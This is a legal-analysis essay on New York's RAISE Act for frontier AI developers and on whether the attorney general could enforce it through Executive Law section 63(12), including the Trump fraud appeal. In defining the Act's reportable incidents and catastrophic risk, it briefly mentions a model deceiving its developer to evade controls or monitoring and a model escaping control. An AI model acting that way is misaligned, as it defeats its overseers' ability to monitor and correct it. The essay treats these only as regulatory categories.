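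Seventeen states, led by Oregon, filed a brief supporting her at the end of October 2026. In *AG Rayfield Leads 17-State Coalition* (Nguyen, 2026), Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, argues that misleading a bank to get a better deal harms others, including honest competitors and the workers and depositors who depend on the bank. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General Ellison to court* (2026) that the brief is meant to protect state attorneys general's power to enforce fraud laws. The attorneys general have an obvious interest in that power, as does any state that has to police a market. Fifteen other states, led by South Carolina, joined a brief supporting Trump at the First Department.

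### What each ruling would mean for a case about illegality

If the Court of Appeals affirms, the illegality prong stays as broad as it is now. The judgment rests partly on that prong, so the court would be upholding a monitor in a case that included illegality. But the crimes involved were all forms of deception, so a company that had openly missed a filing deadline could argue that its case was different. An opinion explaining why the monitor was proper would bind judges throughout the state. If the court addressed only the power to sue, the monitor would still have the support of just two appellate judges.

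A requirement of public harm could be mild or severe. Moulton already requires a public nexus, which the attorney general can meet by showing that the state has an interest in an honest market or in having its laws obeyed. Friedman would require more, but he objected to interfering in private bargains, and that objection has much less force when a company owes its duty to the state, as it does under a law that requires safety reports. Trump's version is the dangerous one for the attorney general because his lawyers apply it to "fraud or illegality" alike. If the court required that widespread harm had already happened, she might be unable to act on repeated breaches of a safety law until somebody was hurt. She would argue that the legislature had already found a danger to the public when it passed the safety law. That seems a good argument, but she would be asking for an exception to a rule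 set by the state's highest court.

The court could instead uphold liability and narrow the injunctions. Trump's lawyers told the First Department that the orders were "breathtakingly overbroad" and prohibited lawful conduct. Shortening the bans on running companies would have little effect on anyone outside the case. A ruling that a monitor may check only conduct connected to the violation would still allow one in an illegality case, and might help the attorney general by confirming that the power exists. But if the court held that section 63(12) doesn't allow monitors at all, she would lose them under both prongs, because the same sentence provides the remedies for each. She could then get a monitor only if the company agreed or another law allowed it.

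Trump might also win on the facts, or on the time limits, without any change to what the statute means. The court could find that James hadn't proved fraud, or send the case back for the trial that Higgitt wanted. Moulton thought a new trial would probably end the case, since one of the main defendants is now president. The evidence has also become more contested. Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer and an important witness for the state, has said he felt "pressured" to testify, and the trial judge has ordered James's office to preserve its notes of meetings with him, according to Law360. A defeat for James on these grounds would end the judgment that keeps the monitor in place. The attorney general could still bring illegality cases against other companies, but she could no longer point to a section 63(12) monitorship that had survived an appeal.

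The court could also decide whether section 63(12) creates a fraud claim of its own, a question it left open in *Credit Suisse*. If the court held that the section does not, James would lose her first claim against Trump, and later attorneys general would have to rely on the illegality prong, which requires proof that a company broke some other law.

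## What the RAISE Act requires and how it punishes violations

The RAISE Act mostly requires AI developers to put information in writing, publish it and report to the state. Large developers have to register, but nobody needs the state's approval to train or release a model, and the Act doesn't set a level of danger above which a model must stay off the market. The legislature explained this approach in the findings at the start of bill S8828, published by the New York State Senate and enacted as chapter 96 of the laws of 2026. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but the legislature thought that not all developers gave the public sufficient and consistent information, which the Act will require from 1 January 2027.

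According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

### Who the Act covers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes the developer makes. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

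A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing. A startup that downloads somebody else's frontier model and adapts it for legal research with little additional computing probably isn't one, even though more than 10^26 operations went into the finished product.

The $500 million revenue test for large developers includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a large technology company counts as a large developer. It is less clear whether the laboratory would count if the technology company held only a big minority stake, because the Act doesn't define control. The test uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 doesn't have the heavier duties until January 2028.

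The Act exempts the Empire AI consortium, a research computing project in the state, and academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities. It applies only to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A model that New Yorkers can use over the internet presumably meets that test.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or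 user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

### What every frontier developer must do

A frontier developer that releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, must publish a transparency report no later than the release. This is easy for a smaller developer. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The developer can include this information in a longer document, such as the system card that many companies already publish with a new model. Giving a model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing doesn't count as releasing it.

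The second duty is not to make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk a developer's frontier models pose or how it manages that risk. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* contains an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive's sincerity doesn't excuse an absurdly optimistic claim. The exception still makes this rule more lenient than the fraud prong of section 63(12), under which good faith is no defense.

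The third duty is to report critical safety incidents to DIGIT. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

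The first three kinds require actual harm. If thieves copied the weights of a very capable model but had not yet used them, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The fourth kind can occur before any harm, but the developer has to judge whether the deception shows a materially higher risk, and engineers could easily disagree about that in good faith.

The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The second trigger is presumably meant to stop a company from postponing the deadline by never making a formal determination, although the word "or" leaves the company some room to argue that it may choose the later date. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within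 24 hours.

DIGIT may accept reports made under a federal law or guidance document instead, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that reported this way would have to send DIGIT copies, and would violate the New York Act if it failed to meet the federal standard.

Members of the public can also report incidents, but they can't use the state's freedom of information law to read the reports developers file. Starting in 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymized totals, but the Act doesn't require DIGIT to publish it.

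### What large developers must do as well

A large developer's transparency reports must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from the new model, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else the developer did to follow its frontier AI framework.

The company also has duties about models it hasn't released. A model used only inside the company never requires a transparency report, however widely employees use it. So every three months the company must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company and DIGIT can agree on a different schedule if it is reasonable.

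The word "any" leaves a gap, because a company that made no assessment would seem to have nothing to summarize. But the company's framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the company committed to an assessment in its framework and then skipped it, it would be breaking that commitment, which the Act separately forbids.

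Companies are probably more likely to commit repeated violations with these summaries than with the incident reports, because a company may go years without a critical safety incident but will normally owe four summaries a year.

Large developers must also keep a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement gives the company's names and addresses and three contact people. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one must list only owners of 50% or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or the model gets a new owner. Large developers also share the cost of running the system.

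### How a company's promise becomes a legal duty

The most unusual obligation concerns the frontier AI framework. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one. The framework has to describe in detail how the company handles ten subjects, including these:

- how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- what it does to reduce the risks it finds;
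- how it reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses outsiders to check its assessments;
- how it protects unreleased model weights.

The company decides which tests to run and what result is bad enough to stop a release, because the Act doesn't specify either. But once the company writes down a rule for itself, it has to follow it.

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new frontier model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and that the company won't release the model until it has the results. A competitor is about to launch something similar, so the company releases its model a week before the results arrive. Without the RAISE Act, the attorney general might have to argue that the promise was misleading when the company made it. Under the Act, she would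 have to prove only that the company was a large frontier developer, that its framework contained the promise and that the company didn't keep it. Reassuring test results wouldn't excuse the company, and neither would the good-faith exception, which covers only false statements.

This gives companies a reason to promise less. A promise to "test every model" is easy to enforce, but a company that promises to "conduct testing where appropriate" can say that it didn't think testing was appropriate. A very vague framework might itself break the law, since the framework must describe the company's practices "in detail", but a judge would have to decide how much detail is enough. A cautious lawyer who might have let the engineers write an ambitious framework before the Act will probably now want to review every commitment in it.

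A company can also change its framework. It must review the document at least once a year, and if it makes a material modification it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Nothing in the Act requires the new version to be as strict as the old one, or the justification to be any good. So a company that finds a promise inconvenient can withdraw it openly, as long as it does so before breaking it. (The Act doesn't explain which version binds the company between the day it makes a change and the day it publishes it. The published version is the fairer answer, because nobody outside the company could know about the other.)

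That weakens the duty, but the duty still has some force. Publicly weakening a safety promise and giving reasons for it is more embarrassing than quietly ignoring the promise. A company rushing to release a model also may not think to amend its framework first.

It is harder to check whether a company has kept the promises in its framework than whether it has published one, because outsiders usually can't tell whether it ran the tests it describes. The company may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it has to explain the redactions where it can and keep the full text for five years. The Act requires a framework to describe how the company uses third parties, but it doesn't require an independent audit, which is one of the additions proposed in StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

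### The penalties

Section 1427, which is also in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), lets the attorney general sue a large frontier developer for a civil penalty in four situations:

1. It fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires.
2. It makes a false or misleading statement that the Act prohibits.
3. It fails to report an incident as required.
4. It fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

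The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, with a maximum of $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. Five violations could cost a company up to $13 million, or about 0.03% of annual revenue for one with $50 billion in revenue. Counsel Stack's *New York Statutes* (2026) still has the superseded 2025 text, with a cap of $10 million.

The section leaves unclear how to count violations. If a company goes 100 days without publishing a framework, it might have committed one violation or 100. One seems the better reading, because the legislature wrote a daily penalty for registration failures and could have done the same here. It is also unclear whether a later violation is "subsequent" if no court has yet penalized the company for an earlier one.

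The third situation covers late incident reports, because a company that reports an incident on the fifth day has not reported it "as required". The first situation is less explicit about time. The attorney general would argue that a document three months late isn't compliant, which is a sensible reading, though a company might answer that it did eventually transmit the document.

Section 1427 sets no penalty for breaching some duties. A large developer must keep the unredacted text of its documents for five years, for instance, but faces no penalty under that section for throwing it away. Nor is there a penalty for skipping the yearly review of the framework, unless the developer commits to one in the framework.

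The bigger omission is that section 1427 penalizes only large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must report critical safety incidents, publish transparency reports and avoid false statements, but the Act provides no penalty if it doesn't. The Act also gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

DIGIT can separately impose a much smaller penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, on a large developer that operates without a current disclosure statement or puts false information in it. If the company doesn't pay its share of the running costs, DIGIT can charge it an amount equal to what it owes. A year without a current statement would cost $365,000, which is unlikely to deter a company that trains frontier models. But DIGIT's penalty comes "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the Act. The attorney general could argue that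 a disclosure statement is also a document that the company must "transmit", and that failing to file it therefore carries the million-dollar penalty as well.

The daily penalty provision has a small drafting problem. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a disclosure statement, but the Act never defines that term. The legislature almost certainly meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, since nobody else has to register, and a court would probably read it that way.

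### The computing threshold

A legislature can more easily write a test based on computing power than one based on whether a model is "dangerously capable." Computing power is a number, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. That number is a reasonable substitute for capability as long as the most capable models also take the most computing power to train.

The RAISE Act's computing threshold stops being a good measure of a model's capability when a developer finds a way to train a better model with less computing. The Act counts only the operations used in training and later modifications, so a model that took fewer than 10^26 of them isn't a frontier model under New York law, however capable it is.

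The company that made it may still be a frontier developer because of an earlier model, since the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit. But that status alone imposes few duties, because nearly all of them also depend on the model.

Take a large developer that trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and later trains a better one with only 6 × 10^25. The Act would treat the newer model roughly like this:

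| Duty | Who owes it | Does it cover the newer model? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Large developers | Doubtful, even if the company chooses to include it |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | No |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Probably not, if the statement concerns only that model |
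| Make no false statements about following the framework | Large developers | Perhaps, if the company has said the framework covers it |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No |
| Summarize risk from internal use | Large developers | No |
| Register and pay a share of costs | Large developers | No, but the company must register if it still operates the older model in New York |

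So the company could release its most capable model without a transparency report, but would have to publish one for a substantial update to the older, weaker model. A rival that had never used more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have no obligations under the Act, regardless of its revenue or how good its models were.

The first row is uncertain because many companies may write one safety framework for all their powerful models, including those below the Act's computing threshold. If a company breaks its framework's rules for a model below the threshold, the attorney general could point out that section 1427 penalizes failure to comply with the company's "own frontier AI framework" and doesn't specify which model the failure must involve. The company would answer that section 1425 limits the whole Act to frontier models, and it seems to have the better argument. A deceptive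 statement about the smaller model could still expose the company to liability under the fraud prong of section 63(12), which has no computing threshold.

The threshold also creates a problem of proof, because the Act doesn't require developers to publish how much computing they used to train a model. An attorney general who relied on an outside estimate could lose her case if the company's training records contradicted it. She would need to get those records before suing, probably by subpoena.

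DIGIT probably can't solve this with a regulation. It can make rules to implement the Act, but the legislature put the number in the definition and gave DIGIT no express power to change it. DIGIT can recommend an amendment in its annual report, but the first report isn't due until 2028.

### DIGIT and the attorney general's AI unit

The Act refers only to an "office" and never names DIGIT. Governor Hochul proposed DIGIT as the state's "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", as quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins. She also proposed that it coordinate policy on online safety, algorithmic pricing and chatbots, so frontier AI would be only one of its concerns.

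DIGIT has had little time to prepare. Hochul announced its first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, just over three months before the Act takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). She also suggested that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". That would probably take a new law, because the extra requirements the Act expressly invites DIGIT to consider concern reporting and publication, such as providing information after an incident or sending frameworks directly to the office.

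EconoTimes reported that large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. That gives them a little over seven weeks from the opening of the portal.

The attorney general's AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, is even newer and was still hiring when James announced it on 17 November. Her newsletter places it in the office's Economic Justice Division, where it will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology. It will also help enforce laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, on chatbot features that may harm children and on AI-made intimate images, StateScoop reported. Violations of those laws are likely to produce identifiable victims and complaints, while a missing quarterly summary about internal risk will produce neither, so RAISE Act enforcement may have to compete for the unit's attention.

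DIGIT will receive the reports, but only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties. The Act requires DIGIT only to "consider" passing incident reports and summaries to her. If DIGIT doesn't share a report, ASSET may not learn that the report was late or that it contradicts something the company has published. The attorney general's lawyers can read the public frameworks and transparency reports, and they can subpoena documents once they suspect a violation, but the Act gives them no automatic access to the confidential filings.

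## Whether violations of the RAISE Act count as illegality under section 63(12)

Nobody seems to have publicly proposed using section 63(12) to enforce the RAISE Act. StateScoop and EconoTimes didn't mention the idea when they reported on James's new AI unit in November 2026. *The AG Line* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Buchalter, comes closest. It predicts in general terms that AI cases will rest on older laws against deception, discrimination and misuse of personal data, citing a 2024 Texas settlement over misleading claims about the accuracy of a healthcare AI product.

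This silence is weak evidence that the route is closed. The Act isn't in force yet, and an attorney general has little to gain from announcing a legal theory before she has a defendant. But it does mean that no judge or opposing lawyer has tested the argument, which would go roughly like this:

1. The RAISE Act imposes legal duties, so a developer that breaches one acts illegally.
2. The developer does so in carrying on its business.
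3. The breaches are repeated or persistent.
4. Nothing in the RAISE Act takes section 63(12) away from the attorney general.

A developer could hardly deny that training and selling models is its business. It could dispute everything else.

### Is a breach of the RAISE Act "illegal"?

Courts have already applied the illegality prong to cases involving a car warranty, a missing teaching license and a cancellation process. A missing safety report seems to be the same kind of case, because the Act's main duties are mandatory. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, for example, a large developer "shall" publish a framework and "shall" send summaries of its risk assessments.

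The developer's best objection is that the legislature explicitly links some laws to section 63(12) but did not do so in the RAISE Act, which suggests that it did not want the same treatment for AI developers. Under section 863 of the General Business Law (New York State Senate, *§ 863. Enforcement*), anyone who repeatedly violates that article "shall be deemed to have engaged in persistent fraud or illegality" for the purposes of section 63(12). The Arts and Cultural Affairs Law has a very similar clause (New York State Senate, *§ 15.17. Enjoining violations*). Both laws let the attorney general seek an injunction and restitution under section 63(12), plus a penalty of up to $500.

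But if such a clause were necessary, the illegality prong would reach only those laws that mention section 63(12). James could not have won her claim against SiriusXM, which rested on a federal statute, because federal statutes don't contain clauses about New York's Executive Law. The clauses also add less than they seem to, because section 63(12) already covers "repeated" illegal acts as well as "persistent" illegality. A law that treats repeated violations as persistent mostly removes an argument that the attorney general would probably have won anyway.

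The attorney general's office doesn't wait for an explicit link, either. A presentation by the New York Attorney General's Office (2023) describes its suit under section 63(12) against The Villages of Orleans, a nursing home, over neglect and understaffing that violated health regulations. Nursing homes have their own regulator, and the same slides mention a separate procedure in which the state's health commissioner asks the attorney general to seek an injunction. Law360's *AG Watch New York's Heightened Enforcement in Real Estate* describes James using section 63(12), among other laws, to address problems traditionally left to housing regulators. The office is willing to use the section this way, but these examples don't show that an appeals court would approve.

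### Is money the only remedy?

*§ 1427. Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets the attorney general sue "to recover a civil penalty" and mentions no other remedy. Courts often infer that a legislature that names one thing meant to exclude others. The developer could strengthen this inference by citing section 899-mm of the General Business Law (New York State Senate), which lets the attorney general seek an injunction, restitution, disgorgement, damages, penalties and even the destruction of unlawfully obtained data. The comparison makes the omission of other remedies from section 1427 look deliberate.

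James would answer that the legislature didn't describe the penalty in section 1427 as exclusive, although it was clearly considering which lawsuits to rule out. Under the next subdivision, nothing in the Act creates a private right of action. The legislature therefore expressly excluded suits by private citizens, and it could have excluded other suits by the attorney general just as easily.

She would then turn to section 1424. Under that section, the Act's duties and obligations are cumulative with those under other laws, don't relieve anyone of other duties, and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law" (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026).

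This helps her, but not quite as much as it first appears to. The subject of the sentence is "the duties and obligations imposed by this article". A penalty is neither a duty nor an obligation, so a careful lawyer for the developer could say that section 1424 stops the Act's *duties* from limiting other remedies and leaves open whether its *penalty section* does. The legislature has written clearer clauses elsewhere:

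- Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 538-A*, nothing in the enforcement section limits rights or remedies "otherwise available under law to the attorney general".
- *N.Y. Educ. Law § 632* also preserves other remedies and names the attorney general.
- The law on immigrant assistance services, in the New York State Senate's *§ 460-j. Other remedies* (2014), keeps any "government authority" free to seek relief under other statutes.

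The first amended print of the 2025 RAISE Act bill, published by the New York State Senate, ended its enforcement section with a similar provision: "This section does not limit the application of other laws." Section 1427 has no such provision.

The developer might also make the weaker argument that section 1424 only preserves old remedies for old wrongs, and doesn't attach them to new duties. But section 63(12) has never been confined to the laws that existed when it was enacted in 1956. Its words "illegal acts" already cover violations of the RAISE Act, so James needs section 1424 only to answer the claim that the Act silently narrowed section 63(12). Section 1424 is good, though not perfect, evidence against that claim.

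### The injunctions that the legislature dropped

The history of the Act is more awkward for her. Governor Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers would amend it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. That version, in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), let the attorney general seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" as well as penalties. (A declaratory judgment states what the law requires without ordering anyone to do it.) The March 2026 amendment repealed the whole article and put a new one in its place:

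| | Original version, signed December 2025 | Replacement, signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, each later violation | $30 million | $3 million |
| Injunction | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Declaratory relief | Yes | Not mentioned |

If James asked for an injunction under section 63(12), the developer would argue that the legislature had passed a bill authorizing injunctions, that the governor had insisted on changes, and that the two sides had settled on a law without that remedy. Allowing the attorney general to get an injunction through an older statute, the developer would say, would undo that bargain. This is probably the strongest argument against her, because the legislature had considered injunctions and didn't simply overlook them.

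How much the injunction's removal proves depends on why it was removed. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that copied California's law almost word for word, and legislators then won a handful of additions. The drafters therefore started from a different text rather than crossing out remedies they disliked in the old enforcement section, and the injunction may have been lost because the new text didn't include it. But legislators did bargain some stronger provisions back in, and the injunction wasn't among them.

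There is also a difference between what the legislature dropped and what section 63(12) offers. The 2025 version would have allowed an injunction after a single violation, while section 63(12) requires repeated or persistent ones. A legislature could sensibly decide that a first mistake should cost a company only money and still expect the state's ordinary law on repeat offenders to apply to it. (The developer would reply that two violations may be enough to count as repeated, so the difference is small in practice.)

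Finally, section 1424, which preserves remedies under existing law, has the same wording as in the early 2025 print, apart from one added "other". The clause mattered less in 2025, because the Act itself provided for injunctions. In 2026 the legislature removed the injunctions but kept the clause. The clause looks like boilerplate, so we shouldn't assume that anyone planned this, but judges interpret the words a legislature enacted.

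### What the *Grasso* decision forbids

No New York decision seems to hold that a law's own penalty rules out the use of section 63(12). Section 63(12) is usually described as a "procedural route", a description an appeals court also used in *State v. Maiorano* (Counsel Stack). This suggests that both can apply, because if section 63(12) supplies the remedy, it shouldn't matter much that the law supplying the duty has only a small remedy of its own.

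The developer's best precedent is a case that didn't involve section 63(12). In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange, then a not-for-profit corporation, agreed to pay its chairman, Richard Grasso, $187.5 million. The attorney general sued, bringing eight claims, six of them against Grasso. Two of the six relied on the not-for-profit law and required proof of fault, such as Grasso's knowledge that a payment was unlawful. The other four were based on judge-made law, and some of them required proof only that the pay was unreasonable.

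The Court of Appeals unanimously dismissed the four claims. In *People v Grasso*, Chief Judge Kaye (2008) wrote that the attorney general had given himself a lower burden of proof than the legislature had chosen. She compared his claims to those of private plaintiffs who sue under a statute that doesn't mention private suits. Courts don't allow such a suit if it would be "incompatible with the enforcement mechanism chosen by the Legislature". She thought the concern was greater when the attorney general sued, because a member of the executive branch shouldn't rewrite the legislature's policy.

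A developer would say that an injunction is incompatible with the RAISE Act's enforcement mechanism, a capped penalty. But *Grasso* differs from an illegality case in two ways. First, James's burden of proof would be no lower, since she would have to prove the same RAISE Act violation, with all the same exceptions, as she would for a penalty. Second, the legislature itself enacted section 63(12). Judges had created the claims that Kaye rejected, so there was a real risk that they would override a statute. Here a court would be reconciling two statutes, one of which contains a clause about preserving remedies.

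"Incompatible" should also mean more than "additional", because a company can both pay a penalty for last year's missing report and obey an order to file this year's.

Property owners connected with a group of nursing homes raised a related objection, telling a court that the attorney general had no authority to sue them under section 63(12) (Trellis, *Memorandum of Law in Reply*, 2024). They argued that her use of the statute went beyond the enforcement power Congress had given state units that investigate Medicaid fraud (Trellis, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss*). That argument wouldn't apply to the RAISE Act, because the attorney general doesn't enforce it using power delegated by Congress.

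James probably has the stronger argument on illegality. The text of section 63(12) and the way courts have used it both support her, while the developer relies mainly on inferences from what the legislature left out. But a judge who gave a good deal of weight to the 2026 bargain could reasonably rule against her.

### Smaller frontier developers

Section 63(12) would make the most difference for smaller frontier developers, which section 1427 doesn't penalize. If section 63(12) is also unavailable, nobody can enforce their duties under the RAISE Act.

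The attorney general could argue that a duty under the Act is binding even if it carries no penalty. Section 1422 supports this argument, because a frontier developer of any size that chooses to follow a federal reporting standard and then fails to meet it commits "a violation of this article". The legislature evidently thought that a smaller developer could violate the Act, even though it set no penalty for doing so. The attorney general could add that courts dislike reading a statute in a way that makes some of its commands meaningless.

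The smaller developer would rely on a different part of *Grasso*. The not-for-profit law required a majority of the whole board to approve an officer's salary, and the attorney general claimed that the exchange's board hadn't done so. Kaye answered that the law imposed the requirement but gave the attorney general no authority to sue over it. The similarity to the RAISE Act is a problem for James. But the not-for-profit law let the corporation itself challenge certain transactions, though only where good faith was lacking, while the RAISE Act gives no one a way to enforce a smaller developer's duties.

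The developer could also argue that the legislature spared small companies on purpose. That is very likely true of the Act's penalties, but section 63(12) has no penalties. It is less clear that the legislature wanted to spare small companies from an order to file a report they already have to file, since such an order adds no burden for a company that obeys the law. Still, a section 63(12) claim against a small developer is more doubtful than one against a large developer, because the Act gives the attorney general some role in policing large developers.

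### Pleading fraud to avoid the good-faith exception

The RAISE Act excuses false statements about catastrophic risk that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the fraud prong of section 63(12) has no such exception. The attorney general can't use the illegality prong against an excused statement, because the statement doesn't violate the Act. It is an open question whether she could plead fraud instead, without relying on the Act.

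Suppose a developer says on its website that its newest model can't give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Its staff tested the model carefully, and an outside laboratory agreed. Six months later, a researcher finds a way of prompting the model that does produce such help. The statement was false from the start, but everyone involved had good reason to believe it. The company's honest belief protects it under the RAISE Act but is no defense under the fraud prong of section 63(12), which applies because the false statement could mislead readers.

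The wording of the Act helps the attorney general here. The exception begins "this subdivision shall not apply", so it limits one subdivision of the RAISE Act and doesn't make the statement lawful for all purposes. Under section 1424, the Act doesn't relieve anyone of duties under other laws. If the attorney general could have sued over the same statement before the Act existed, it would be strange for a law intended "to create more transparency" to take that power away.

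But this is much closer to what *Grasso* prohibits. The attorney general would be suing over the kind of statement that the RAISE Act covers, but choosing a claim with a lower burden of proof. The legislature also seems to have thought about fault. The early print of the 2025 bill, which the New York State Senate published, banned only false or misleading statements that a developer made "knowingly". The final Act is stricter because it also covers unreasonable mistakes, but it doesn't punish reasonable ones. A fraud claim would punish those too, without the legislature's approval.

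But a fraud claim under section 63(12) differs from the four claims against Grasso, which Kaye described as resting on the not-for-profit law "but clothed in the common law". Those claims took their standards from a statute and left out its requirement of fault. A fraud claim under section 63(12) takes nothing from the RAISE Act, because the section has its own definition of fraud, which the legislature enacted in 1965. It is hard to predict how a court would weigh these points, but the developer has a better chance here than in the dispute about illegality. James would also lose if the Court of Appeals decided that section 63(12) doesn't create a fraud claim of its own.

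Even if she won, the judge would have discretion over the remedy and little reason to issue an injunction against a company that had tested carefully and corrected its website as soon as it learned of the mistake.

The fraud prong would be more useful against a company that didn't correct its website. The RAISE Act's exception covers a statement that "was made" in good faith. A company that posted an honest statement in January, learned in July that it was wrong and left it up until December could argue that it made the statement only once, in January. A court might well reject that argument, but the attorney general could avoid it by pleading under the fraud prong that the company deceived readers from July onward. The company knew the truth by then, so an objection based on *Grasso* would be much weaker.

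### Section 349 as an alternative

New York's main consumer protection law, section 349 of the General Business Law, also forbids deception, and the attorney general wouldn't have to show that the deception was repeated. The section covered only deception until the FAIR Business Practices Act of 2025 added "unfair" and "abusive" practices. Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* explains that only the attorney general can sue over these additions.

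The 2025 version would have gone further by removing a court-imposed limit that let her sue only over "consumer-oriented" practices. Hochul agreed to sign it on the understanding that the legislature would restore the limit. The legislature did so, and Hochul signed that amendment on 27 March 2026, the same day as the new RAISE Act.

The amendment matters for AI because a catastrophe could hurt people who never used the model involved. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Under the 2025 wording, injury to people other than consumers would also have counted, but the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8811* (2026) deleted that part. If a model contributed to a weapon or a cyberattack, its developer could argue that the victims' injuries have nothing to do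 with consumers.

Section 349 fits a misleading safety claim aimed at a chatbot's users fairly well. It fits a late report to DIGIT badly, since no consumer ever sees the report. The options compare roughly as follows, assuming that RAISE Act violations count as illegality:

| | RAISE Act penalty | Section 63(12), illegality | Section 63(12), fraud | Section 349 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition or persistence required? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
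| Excuses a reasonable statement made in good faith? | Yes | Yes | No, unless *Grasso* applies | No such exception |
| Injunction? | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civil penalty? | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None | None | Up to $5,000 per violation, or $10,000 for seniors |
| Covers a late incident report? | Yes, from a large developer | Yes | Only if the delay amounts to concealment | Probably not |

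Before suing under section 349, the attorney general must normally give the company ten calendar days to explain in writing why she shouldn't. She can skip this if she is seeking preliminary relief and finds that notice would be against the public interest.

The attorney general can combine claims, as her office did against Shake A Paw. In a complaint about a misleading safety page, she could seek a penalty under the RAISE Act and an injunction under both section 349 and section 63(12). If the judge accepted the section 349 claim, the court might never need to decide the harder question of whether a RAISE Act violation counts as illegality under section 63(12), at least for that page.

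### An example with three violations

Imagine a large frontier developer whose staff determine on 1 March 2027 that a critical safety incident has occurred. The report is due by 4 March and arrives on the 9th. In the summer the company assesses the risks of using its models internally but never sends DIGIT the summary that is due. In September it announces that an outside laboratory has reviewed its newest model under its frontier AI framework, when in fact only its own employees did. (The framework made outside review optional, so skipping the review broke no promise. Only the announcement was false.)

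Each of these falls under section 1427. If a court counts them as three successive violations, the maximum penalty is $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other two, or $7 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in a little over an hour. If the court decides that a violation is "subsequent" only after an earlier one has led to a judgment, all three are first violations and the maximum falls to $3 million. Under the original 2025 version, the maximum by the first method would have been $70 million, and the court could also have issued an injunction. A judge would probably award much less than the maximum, because the amount depends on severity and filing a report five days late isn't very severe.

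An injunction under section 63(12) would require repeated or persistent illegality. The company broke three different rules once each, by being late, leaving out a summary and making a false announcement. The statutory definition of "repeated" includes the "repetition" of an illegal act, and the company has a decent argument that it hasn't repeated anything.

James would reply that the main sentence of section 63(12) covers "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts", in the plural, and that a company with three illegal acts in seven months has repeatedly acted illegally. Most people would probably use "repeated" that way. This reading also avoids the odd result that a company could break every rule in the Act once a year without its violations counting as repeated. But the definition doesn't clearly settle the point.

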